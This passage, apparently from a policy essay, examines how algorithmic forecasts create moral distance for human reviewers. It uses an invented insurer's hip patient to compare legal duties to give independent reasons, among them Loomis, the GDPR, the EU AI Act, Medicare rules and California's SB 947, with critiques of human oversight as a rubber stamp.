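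The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2016) tried to measure felt responsibility as it happened. Volunteers pressed a key that could cost another person money or give them a mild shock, sometimes by choice and sometimes on orders, and then estimated the delay before a tone sounded. People tend to perceive a shorter delay when they feel that they caused the tone, and the volunteers perceived a longer one under orders. This is the most direct support for a drop in felt responsibility, although a judgement about milliseconds is very different from a caseworker's sense of what she has done. The study also did not test whether distance has the same effect.

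### From the laboratory to the office

The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman used Milgram's results in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) to explain how officials who would never have struck anyone helped to organise mass murder. He argued that moral inhibitions depend on closeness. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin quote him as saying that it is "quite easy to be cruel towards a person we neither see nor hear". In his account, a bureaucracy puts many steps between an official and the result, and divides the work so finely that no single task looks cruel. Officials then judge themselves by how well they do the task, and come to see the people affected as quantities. A clerk, for example, can take pride in an accurate railway timetable without thinking about who is on the train.

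Milgram's figures fit this view only roughly. Bauman thought it harder to hurt someone we can hear, but hearing the learner's cries made almost no difference to obedience. The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) poses a bigger problem for Bauman. It showed that a battalion of middle-aged German reserve policemen shot Jewish civilians at close range, and that only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted their commander's first offer to be excused. Distance may make cruelty easier, but people under pressure from a group and its leaders have been cruel without it.

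Bauman also does not distinguish between distance in space, time, organisation and description, which can vary independently. A reviewer could work down the corridor from her patients and know them only through forecasts. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that killing through a screen is easier because the opponent's face and body are hidden. But he also observes that surveillance cameras can reverse this effect, because a drone pilot thousands of miles away may watch a man's daily life closely enough to see him as a person again. An insurer that moved its reviewers into the nursing facility without changing what their screens show might therefore achieve very little.

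Distance by description, in which a patient is described by a number such as "17 days", is the kind most specific to scores, and the evidence for it is shaky. In an experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people gave an average of $2.38 out of $5 to a charity after reading about one hungry girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the study and found no such difference. Giving to a stranger also differs from refusing a patient, so neither result is much evidence about whether a forecast makes a refusal easier.

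### A screen as a buffer

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) applies the idea of distance to computers that recommend decisions, with weapons as its main examples. In the 2003 Iraq war, operators of the American Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto what the computer proposed, and the system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

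Cummings argues that an interface can become a *moral buffer*, letting users distance themselves ethically from their actions. The screen makes the person on the other side seem remote, and the recommendation seems to come from an authority, so the operator feels that the machine is in charge. She suspects that the computer works like an extra member of a group, to whom everyone can shift some of the responsibility, and she advises designers to involve as few people as possible in a decision. She treats the buffer as distinct from Bandura's moral disengagement but thinks it can lead to it. At the insurer, the forecast at the top of the screen would be the buffer, and saying "the model decided" would be the disengagement.

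Cummings argues by analogy, since she did not compare people who used different screens. She relies partly on Milgram, and says that 70% of volunteers refused when they could see the learner. That figure comes from the condition in which they had to hold his hand down. When he was only in the room, 60% refused.

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin extend the argument to AI in business. They add cultural distance, as when a university scores foreign applicants by the standards of its own country. In Spain only one student in twenty gets the highest grade, so a simple conversion marks Spanish applicants down. They also list three sources of bureaucratic distance: hierarchy, complicated processes, and applying general principles without looking at the individual case. In one of their examples, an algorithm rated Amazon delivery drivers and fired them by email. They suggest that a human manager might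 have driven the same route and would have had to speak to the driver before firing him.

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin respond with the *ethics of care*, which they offer as a supplement to principles. This tradition, which began with Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings in the 1980s, holds that acting well means attending to particular people, including their needs, their circumstances and how much they depend on others. In the hip patient's case, a reviewer following it would ask who will help her to the bathroom at night, which the model has no field for. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin accept that distance is also useful, because a decision-maker who never meets the people affected has fewer chances to favour some of them.

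They also write that AI creates moral distance because it leaves no human in the loop, but the reviewer is in the loop and is still distant from the patient. Putting a person back in may not bring anyone closer to the patient if that person works from the same screen.

### Power over the patient, and none over the quota

The reviewer can end the patient's care, and the patient can do nothing to her in return. Several experiments suggest that this kind of power makes people less aware of others.

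Galinsky and colleagues (2006), in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, asked some people to recall a time when they had power over someone, and others a time when someone had power over them. Each person then drew a capital E on their forehead. Someone who doesn't imagine how the letter looks to others draws it facing themselves, so it looks backward to everyone else. In the high-power group 33% did this, compared with 12% in the low-power group. People who had recalled having power were also worse at reading emotions from photographs of faces.

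Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) had pairs of strangers tell each other about something that had made them suffer. Listeners with a stronger sense of their own power felt less distress and less compassion. This study comes closer to testing the situational view, because the speaker was in the room and the suffering was real. But the researchers measured people's sense of power rather than assigning it, so people who feel less for others may simply be more likely to think of themselves as powerful.

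Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010), in *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, found that people made to feel powerful condemned cheating more strongly than others did, but also cheated more in a dice game. In a final experiment, people who thought they had not deserved their power judged themselves more strictly than they judged others. The concern would therefore be an executive who believes he earned his position. Diederik Stapel later admitted to inventing data in many other studies, so this result needs independent confirmation more than most.

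Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the letter-drawing experiment in Many Labs 3, which tested ten published findings at 20 universities and online, and found no sign that recalling power changed how people drew the letter. The original experiment also had no neutral group, so even a real difference might have come from the people who had just remembered being powerless. These problems don't show that power is harmless. Recalling an episode for a few minutes is a weak imitation of ten years as an executive, and its failure to change behaviour is little evidence of what those years do. But the failed replication does remove much of the experimental support for the claim that power makes people overlook those they have power over. Overbeck and Park (2001) found evidence against that claim when they gave students the role of either a professor or a student in an exchange of emails. The ones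 with power remembered more about the individuals they dealt with.

The same reviewer has hardly any power inside the insurer. She did not set the quota and may lose her job if she ignores it. Milgram's volunteers were in a similar position, with power over the learner but an experimenter telling them to continue. If the reviewer's power over patients is the problem, she will not notice that the woman cannot stand, but if her lack of power at work is the problem, she will notice and feel that it is not her responsibility to fix. Algorithms can further reduce workers' power by taking away their discretion, which experiments on delegation to machines examine more directly. The executive has power over patients and can also change the system, so only the first explanation can apply to him.

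### Many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a related difficulty that she called the problem of *many hands*. When many people contribute to a computer system, the people whose work most directly caused a harm are often not the ones who made the decisions.

At the insurer, it could happen like this. The engineer trains the model on how long past patients stayed, because those are the figures he has. Some of those patients left early because their insurers stopped paying, so the model learns to forecast short stays for people who needed longer ones. The vendor tells the executive that the forecast is only a guide. The executive passes it to the manager, who wants consistent decisions and caps overrides at 3 in 100. The reviewer stays under the cap. Nobody decided that a woman who cannot stand should go home, and each person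 can give a sensible reason for their own step.

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) argue that machine learning has made this worse. One team defines the problem and picks the data, another trains the model, and others run and monitor it. Many of them start from a general-purpose model that a large company trained for no particular use. If the result is biased, the fault may lie with that company for not stating the model's limits, or with the people who ignored them. Errors are also easier to dismiss, because a developer who promised 94% accuracy can describe any mistake as one of the expected 6%. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing a harm through all these people and companies as a solvable technical problem.

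The problem of many hands is mainly that outsiders have trouble telling whom to blame. It lowers felt responsibility only if the people inside also lose track of their part. Widder and Nafus (2023) found signs of this in their interviews with 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*. The engineers often did not see the questions in ethics guidelines as theirs to answer. They built one module and thought of harm as a matter for whoever came before or after them in the chain. In the interviews and survey for *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues heard from software engineers who did have ethical concerns but often lacked the power to act on them or feared for their jobs.

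An engineer who says "that's for the customer to check" might not feel responsible, might be making an excuse, or might be right. Researchers can't easily tell which from an interview. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, separates feeling responsible from being responsible. He argues that people who use AI have enough indirect control to deserve blame for harm they could have foreseen, so there is no gap in blameworthiness. On his account, an engineer who feels no responsibility may still be at fault. He worries instead about a psychological gap, in which these people fail to see the outcome as their own.

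### Bringing the patient into the room

If distance makes reviewers feel less responsible, the obvious remedy is to reduce the distance. The reviewer could phone the patient before refusing, or hold a short hearing with her and her doctor. An appeal would let the patient respond after the refusal, but many people may not appeal.

One small obedience study, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, tested the effect of contact with the learner. Half of the 80 volunteers taught the learner the material before testing him, and the other half only tested him. Nine of the 40 who had taught him refused to go on to 150 volts, compared with four of the 40 who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experimenter had to urge the teachers on more often, and that difference was significant. A few minutes of working together may therefore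 have made people more reluctant, but most still did as they were told.

In 1999 Cook County, which includes Chicago, moved most of its felony bail hearings from the courtroom to closed-circuit television. *Efficiency and Cost* (Diamond, Bowman and colleagues, 2010) found that average bail then rose by about half in those cases, while it did not change in the kinds of case that stayed in person. The distance view predicts this result. But the television link also had a poor picture and made it hard for defendants to talk to their lawyers, and either problem could have led to higher bail without any change in how the judges felt.

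Eagly (2015) found a different mechanism in American immigration courts. In *Remote Adjudication in Immigration*, detained people who appeared by video were more likely to be deported than those who appeared in person, but judges did not reject their claims more often. The people on video were less likely to make a claim or to have a lawyer. A hearing may help the patient mainly by letting her argue her case, whether or not it makes the reviewer feel more responsible.

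Contact with patients also has drawbacks. A patient who is articulate and likeable may get more days than one who is confused or rude, even though the confused patient probably needs them more. Reviewers can't call forty patients a day when they have twelve minutes per file, so the insurer would have to hire more reviewers or reserve the calls for refusals.

The timing of the call could also help distinguish this view from the self-protection view. If the reviewer speaks to the patient before deciding, she may grant more days under either view. If they speak a week after a refusal, the distance view predicts that the reviewer will want to reverse her decision, whereas the self-protection view predicts that she will find new reasons why it was right. The insurer could randomly assign each call to one of these times and count the reversals.

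None of this would help a reviewer who has used up her overrides and already knows that the patient needs ten more days. A call would only make her feel worse about signing. In her case, the contact has to involve someone who can change the quota, for example by having the manager or the executive sit in on appeals.

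## The view that a named person should give independent reasons

Lawyers have long favoured requiring whoever signs a decision to write down why, which costs less than bringing patients and managers into the room. This requirement does not depend on knowing whether the reviewer is inattentive, deceiving herself or resigned, because in each case she has to write something that someone else can check.

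The idea comes from *due process*, the American constitutional principle that the government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Courts have extended it to welfare benefits. At a minimum, the person must learn what the government intends to do and have a chance to respond. The principle does not apply to private insurers, but legislators have placed similar duties on insurers and employers.

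### What written reasons are for

The law professor Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), applied the principle to software that American agencies were using to decide who received benefits. One of her main examples was Colorado's benefits system, CBMS. Its programmers had changed some of the state's rules while translating them into code. Food stamp applicants were asked whether they were beggars, and breast cancer patients faced income limits that the law did not allow. Someone who lost her benefits could ask for a hearing, but CBMS kept no record of the rules it had applied, and Citron expected hearing officers to presume that the computer was right.

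Citron proposed that every such system keep an audit trail recording the facts and rules behind each small step and the name of whoever entered and assessed the facts. Agencies would train hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain in detail any reliance on the computer's decision, including which of its findings they had used. Where officials had discretion, the software could require them to enter their reasons and the weight they gave each factor. Citron did not want agencies to give up computers, and in *The Automated Administrative State* she and Ryan Calo later argued that agencies should adopt such tools when the tools strengthen the agencies' legitimacy.

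At the insurer, a reviewer who has to write about the patient must first open the chart, because she can't describe a patient she knows only as "17 days". Whether writing also improves her judgment has to be tested in experiments. The note may also expose a mistake. If she writes that the patient needs two people to lift her, she or an auditor may notice that this doesn't support sending the patient home.

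The note also gives the patient something to dispute. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, argued that people need meaningful opportunities to challenge decisions based on scores that miscategorize them. If the note names the reviewer, she has to answer for it, which makes it harder for her to think of her signature as a formality.

A duty to explain why one relied on a computer is weaker than a duty to give reasons that would hold without it. The reviewer could write, "I followed the forecast because it has been within two days for most hip patients." That explains her reliance and might be a good reason, but it doesn't support her decision without the forecast.

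### A judge and a risk score

The clearest legal form of the stronger duty comes from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be.

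Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed two sentences that included six years of confinement. Loomis argued that using COMPAS had violated due process because he could not check its accuracy, since its maker, Northpointe, kept the method secret. He also objected that the assessment was based on how a group behaved and took account of his sex.

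The court rejected these arguments but limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but not as the deciding factor. Every sentencing report that contains a score must carry written cautions, including one that nobody had yet completed a study of the score's accuracy in Wisconsin. The judge must also give reasons other than the score that "independently support the sentence imposed."

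That last requirement is almost the definition of an independent justification. A known official has to give reasons on the record that support the sentence without relying on the score, and the defendant can then challenge those reasons on appeal.

The court's rule requires reasons that are independent of the score, but those reasons may rest on the same facts. COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview, so a judge who cites both a long record and a high score is partly citing the record twice. The court still treated Loomis's criminal history as a separate factor.

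The court applied its rule to Loomis in a less reassuring way. After Loomis challenged the sentence, Horne said that it "would have been exactly the same" if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. The court accepted this and added that Horne had given the score little or no weight. Yet at sentencing, Horne had named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation. He may have remembered his reasoning accurately, but nobody could check, and he had an interest in defending his sentence.

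Horne was answering a question about his own mind, whether he would have decided the same way without the score. It is better to ask whether the other reasons on the record are enough to support the sentence, which anyone who reads the transcript can try to judge. In Loomis's case they probably are, since his lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had not referred to COMPAS.

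Two of the judges wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack clarified that a judge may *consider* COMPAS, weighing it with everything else, but may not *rely* on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She admitted that her own court had not understood COMPAS. It had questioned both sides' lawyers about how the score worked and got few answers. It still refused to let Northpointe file a brief, although Abrahamson thought "the court needed all the help it could get."

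Abrahamson's proposal is closer to Citron's, since both would have the official explain the use of the tool, whereas the majority wanted reasons apart from the tool. A judge could do either without the other. She might explain COMPAS's error rates very well and then follow its score blindly, or she might have sound reasons of her own and not know how the score works.

### Striking out the forecast

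The insurer could apply the majority's condition to its refusals. Here are two invented notes, each supporting a refusal on day 16.

> The patient is progressing as expected for her age and diagnosis. Patients with this profile usually meet their goals within 17 days. Further inpatient care is not medically necessary.

> She needs one person's help to get from bed to chair, as her doctor says. The therapist's notes show no change since day 9, and the therapist recommends two sessions a week, which a visiting therapist can provide. Her son lives with her, is at home all day and practised the transfer on day 14.

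The first note never mentions the forecast, so a manager who searched for the word would find nothing wrong. But the reviewer could have written all of it without opening the chart. A test that catches this needs three steps:

1. Strike out the forecast, and every statement that someone could have written from the forecast screen alone.
2. Give what is left, together with the insurer's coverage rule, to a second reviewer who has not seen the forecast, and ask whether it supports a refusal.
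3. Check the remaining facts against the chart.

Step 1 removes everything in the first note, because the patient's age and diagnosis, though accurate, are equally true of patients who needed forty days. It leaves the second note intact. If the insurer pays for a nursing facility only while a patient needs daily skilled care, the second reviewer could reasonably agree to the refusal. She could also disagree, and the insurer would then know exactly what she disputed.

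A quicker check is to imagine that the forecast had been 40 days. Whoever wrote the first note would then have had to write that the patient needed more time, but the second note could have stayed the same.

A refusal that passes the test can still be wrong. The son may have told the therapist that he is home all day when he works nights. But the patient can point out the mistake, and the insurer can check it.

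When a patient's therapist records progress every day and nobody is waiting at home, the reviewer must either grant the extra days or give a false reason for refusing them. The rule then conflicts with the manager's cap on overrides, which allows the insurer's reviewers to grant extra days in 3% of cases. By comparison, Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a risk score in about 10% of cases, according to guidance that the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited.

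### A human who takes part

Few rules require as much as *Loomis*. Many require only that a person take part in the decision, or that someone explain it afterwards, and an organisation can do both without having any reason that would pass the test.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

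Because the article covers only decisions made *solely* by automated means, an organisation can try to avoid it by having a person sign off on the decision. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) pointed out that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. He also quoted a warning that they may "rubber stamp" its output because they lack the time, context or skills to do anything else.

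The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have owed her much, since the agency would not have made a decision and the lender could not have explained the score. On this reasoning, a European insurer that let its reviewers depart from a forecast in only 3 cases out of 100 would struggle to show that the reviewers were deciding.

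But the SCHUFA judgment does not oblige the lender to give reasons apart from the score, and neither does the same court's 2025 judgment about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In the 2025 case, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated process used their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. Such an explanation helps people challenge the score.

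The AI Act deals mainly with the conditions under which the overseer reviews a system's output. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to build them so that a person can understand the output, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse the result. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires the overseer to write anything about the affected person.

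Article 86 does give that person a right to an explanation, which must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. "The model forecast 17 days and you had reached day 16" might be enough. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, which the Act defines as whoever uses a system "under its authority" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). That would be the insurer rather than the reviewer, so no named individual has to answer to the patient.

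The European Union has also postponed many of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the duties for systems used in employment, education and credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended *Article 113* sets a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers the chapter that contains Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in another chapter, but it depends on the postponed rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect until December 2027.

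The UK has moved away from the EU's wording. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". A reviewer who reads the chart and is free to disagree would probably count as involved, whatever she writes afterwards. Canada's federal government requires a human to make the final decision in its two highest-risk categories, and departments must send an explanation with a refusal. But the official who decides may still cite the system's output as the reason.

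### Reasons from the patient's own record

American rules on health insurance come closer to the test. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. They must base decisions about whether care is medically necessary on the patient's own history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or another suitable professional must review a refusal before the plan issues it.

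In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare issued guidance that discussed a case much like the hip patient's. It said a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but may not end care on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. If the invented insurer were a Medicare Advantage plan, the first note would not justify the refusal.

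California's SB 1120 applies a similar rule to health insurers that the state regulates. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide that care is not medically necessary, and an algorithm may not base its output solely on data about groups. State law already required insurers to give clinical reasons for such refusals and to tell the patient's doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. Of all these rules, California's come closest to requiring a named person to give independent reasons. California has since gone further with AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

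On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which applies a version of this idea to the workplace. It forbids employers to discipline or fire someone based solely on an automated system's output. An employer that relies *primarily* on the output must have a person corroborate the decision, and must not use the output if that person finds it wrong or can't corroborate it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds from her file that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the output to fire her.

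The bill lost the word "independent" as it moved through the legislature. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, his office promised "human oversight and independent verification" in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". By the time the bill passed, his office promised only "human oversight and verification" in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

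TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that reviewers must supply their own evidence, which seems to overstate the duty. According to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026), the bill allows reviewers to corroborate the output with either the data behind it or other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. A manager who only rereads the timecards would see the same absences that the software detected. Like Loomis's judge, she would have a reason that doesn't depend on the output, but she would miss the leave because it is recorded elsewhere.

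The employee may not learn what the manager found either. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) lists what the employer must tell her: that it relied primarily on the system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She can also ask for a description of her data that the system used. The list does not include the corroborating evidence. She could therefore receive a letter stating that somebody checked, which would help her little more than "agree with forecast" would help the patient.

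An employer might also avoid the duty to corroborate by denying that it relied "primarily" on the software. *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (ITPro, 2026) names the state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors as the enforcers, and they may have to decide what counts as relying "primarily" on software. The law does not cover hiring. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" (*California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*, Mondaq, 2025).

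The table compares these duties as they stood in October 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who must act | To whom, and when | Must the reasons stand without the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* (Wisconsin) | Decided July 2016 | The sentencing judge | The defendant, on the record, at sentencing | Yes |
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies since May 2018; the European Commission proposed new wording in November 2025 | The organisation | The affected person can demand human intervention after the decision | No |
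| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The supplier designs for oversight; the deployer assigns it | Nobody is owed reasons; oversight takes place during use | No |
| AI Act Article 86 | Probably little effect before December 2027 | The deployer | The affected person, on request, after the decision | No |
| UK, "meaningful human involvement" | In force since February 2026 | The organisation | The affected person gets information, and human intervention on request, after the decision | No |
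| Canada's directive | In force since 2019 | The federal department | The affected person, with the refusal in higher-risk cases | No |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Apply since January 2024 | The plan, with a qualified professional's review | The patient, before her care ends, with more detail if she appeals | Largely; a forecast alone is not enough |
| California SB 1120 | In force since January 2025 | A licensed professional | The patient and her doctor, with the refusal | Largely; the decision needs clinical reasons |
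| California SB 947 | Signed 30 September 2026; applies from 1 July 2027 | A human reviewer for the employer | The reviewer corroborates before the decision; the employee then gets a notice | Partly; the data behind the output may be enough |

One of the two National Law Review articles gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for SB 947, but the other gives 1 July, as does TechRadar.

### Reasons invented afterwards

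A reviewer can decide first and look for reasons later. A hip patient's chart might run to eighty pages, and a physician who wants to refuse can usually find a day in it when the patient was doing well. She may not have to search, since software can now draft a plausible clinical paragraph from a chart in seconds. Both the recommendation and the reasons for it would then come from software, and the physician would add only her signature.

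Supporters of the requirement can reply that they want a justification the patient and her doctor can check, whatever first led the reviewer to her decision. Citron similarly argued that her proposals did not require anyone to examine an official's convictions for signs of bias, which the Supreme Court had declined to do in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). Every hearing officer would receive the same warning and give the same kind of explanation, so nobody would have to find out which of them trusted computers too much.

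They can also reply that even an invented reason needs facts. Kunda argued that people need respectable support for the conclusion they want. If that is right, a reviewer who can't count the forecast as a reason has to find that support in the chart, and some charts contain nothing that would support a refusal.

The order of work matters too. The insurer could hide the forecast until the reviewer had recorded her findings and her own estimate. If she then changed her mind, she would have to say what she had misjudged in the chart. Judge Horne similarly said that he had identified the factors in Loomis's history and then turned to COMPAS, which supported them. But he was describing his reasoning from memory, whereas the insurer's software could record the order. None of the rules in the table requires this order.

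An auditor can also compare a reviewer's reasons across files. A reviewer who invents a reason for each file will eventually contradict herself. She might treat a son at home as decisive in March, then ignore a daughter at home in April. An auditor with two hundred of her notes could find such contradictions, as well as the same paragraph pasted into thirty notes. Supporters would treat paragraphs drafted by software the same way as pasted ones, and might add that the reviewer should defend her note in person if the patient appeals.

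All of this assumes that someone reads the notes. A confused patient with no family may never appeal, and a reviewer who knows that nobody audits her files can write almost anything. She can also favour the insurer whenever a chart reasonably supports either decision, and still pass the test. Supporters can accept this discretion because judges have it too, and because a patient is better off with a one-sided reason that can be checked than with only a number.

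They have a harder time explaining why the letter should carry the reviewer's name. If the patient's daughter calls the number, she will reach a physician who has twelve minutes per file, has no overrides left, and can't tell her why the limit is 3 in 100.

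## The views that human sign-off is the wrong remedy

The physician who takes that call had no say in the limit. Some critics conclude that the insurer should answer for the model and the quota, and that her signature mainly lets it avoid doing so. Others think that the forecast is right more often than she is, and that the insurer should therefore follow it by default and let her depart from it only when she can explain why.

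### People cannot do the job that policies give them

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green first argues that people are poor at overseeing algorithms. An overseer has to notice wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, but in most of the studies he reviews, people reject accurate advice and accept inaccurate advice. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favored release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with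 the same score.

Policies that ask for "meaningful" oversight usually want the overseer to have the power to overrule the algorithm, to understand it, and to weigh all other relevant factors. Green replies that judges already have the power to overrule and tend to use it badly. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. He also points out that an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

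Green argues that ineffective human oversight does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called the output a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief and the companies behind the system all blamed the people who had used it. Green accepts that the detectives investigated badly, but the chief had kept the system in use and had himself admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

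Green finds the same false comfort in *Loomis*. A risk score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to show a judge a score that may be used only to support the sentence she would have imposed anyway.

Better overseers would not satisfy him either, because he thinks some uses of algorithms are unjust however accurate the algorithms are, and that competent oversight would make those uses harder to oppose.

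### The nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation rather than the person at the controls.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor core, so operators inferred it from a tank, which stayed full. They concluded the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and about a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, yet newspapers blamed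 "human error". A presidential commission found faults throughout the plant's organisation, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety culture. So a person can be at fault and still be in the crumple zone, if other people with as much control, or more, escape blame. Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they show that this happens but not how often.

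A newspaper might print the insurer's refusal letter with the reviewer's name at the bottom. The executive could then truthfully say that a qualified physician made the final decision.

Whether the reviewer protects the patient or the executive depends on her job, which lawmakers rarely specify. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine jobs that a human in an algorithmic decision might have. The table's last column applies them to the invented insurer.

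| Job | Purpose | Does the reviewer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and adapt the output to the case | Barely; the quota stops her after 3 in 100 |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | No; she cannot switch the model off |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Only if her note is about the patient |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person | Hardly; she never speaks to her |
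| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Yes; her name is on the letter |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Yes, by about twelve minutes a file |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in work | Yes |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people who deal with it | Yes; she turns a forecast into a letter |

She contributes least in the roles that would most help the patient. An insurer would have to remove the quota and give her more time if it wanted her to correct errors, but it wouldn't have to change anything if it only wanted someone to blame.

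Crootof and colleagues warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they notice that an algorithm lacks judgment, add a person who has some, and assume that the pair will combine the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues do not conclude that the person should be removed. They want lawmakers to say what the person is for and then regulate the whole arrangement, including the screen, the training and the organisation, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

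### Making the institution prove its case

Green would shift the burden to agencies, which would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous and open testing, the agency could rely mainly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people would decide alone. They would also decide alone in mixed cases, unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

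Those experiments would test people and the algorithm together, first with lay people in a laboratory, then with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor overrides after adoption. Then the public, or a body answerable to it, would approve or reject the proposal. Green bases this process on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. For a private insurer, a state insurance regulator could play a similar role.

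No such rule binds the insurer, but lawmakers and companies have begun to try outside scrutiny of institutions in other areas of AI. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act goes further than similar laws in California and New York by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. The requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits begin a year later.

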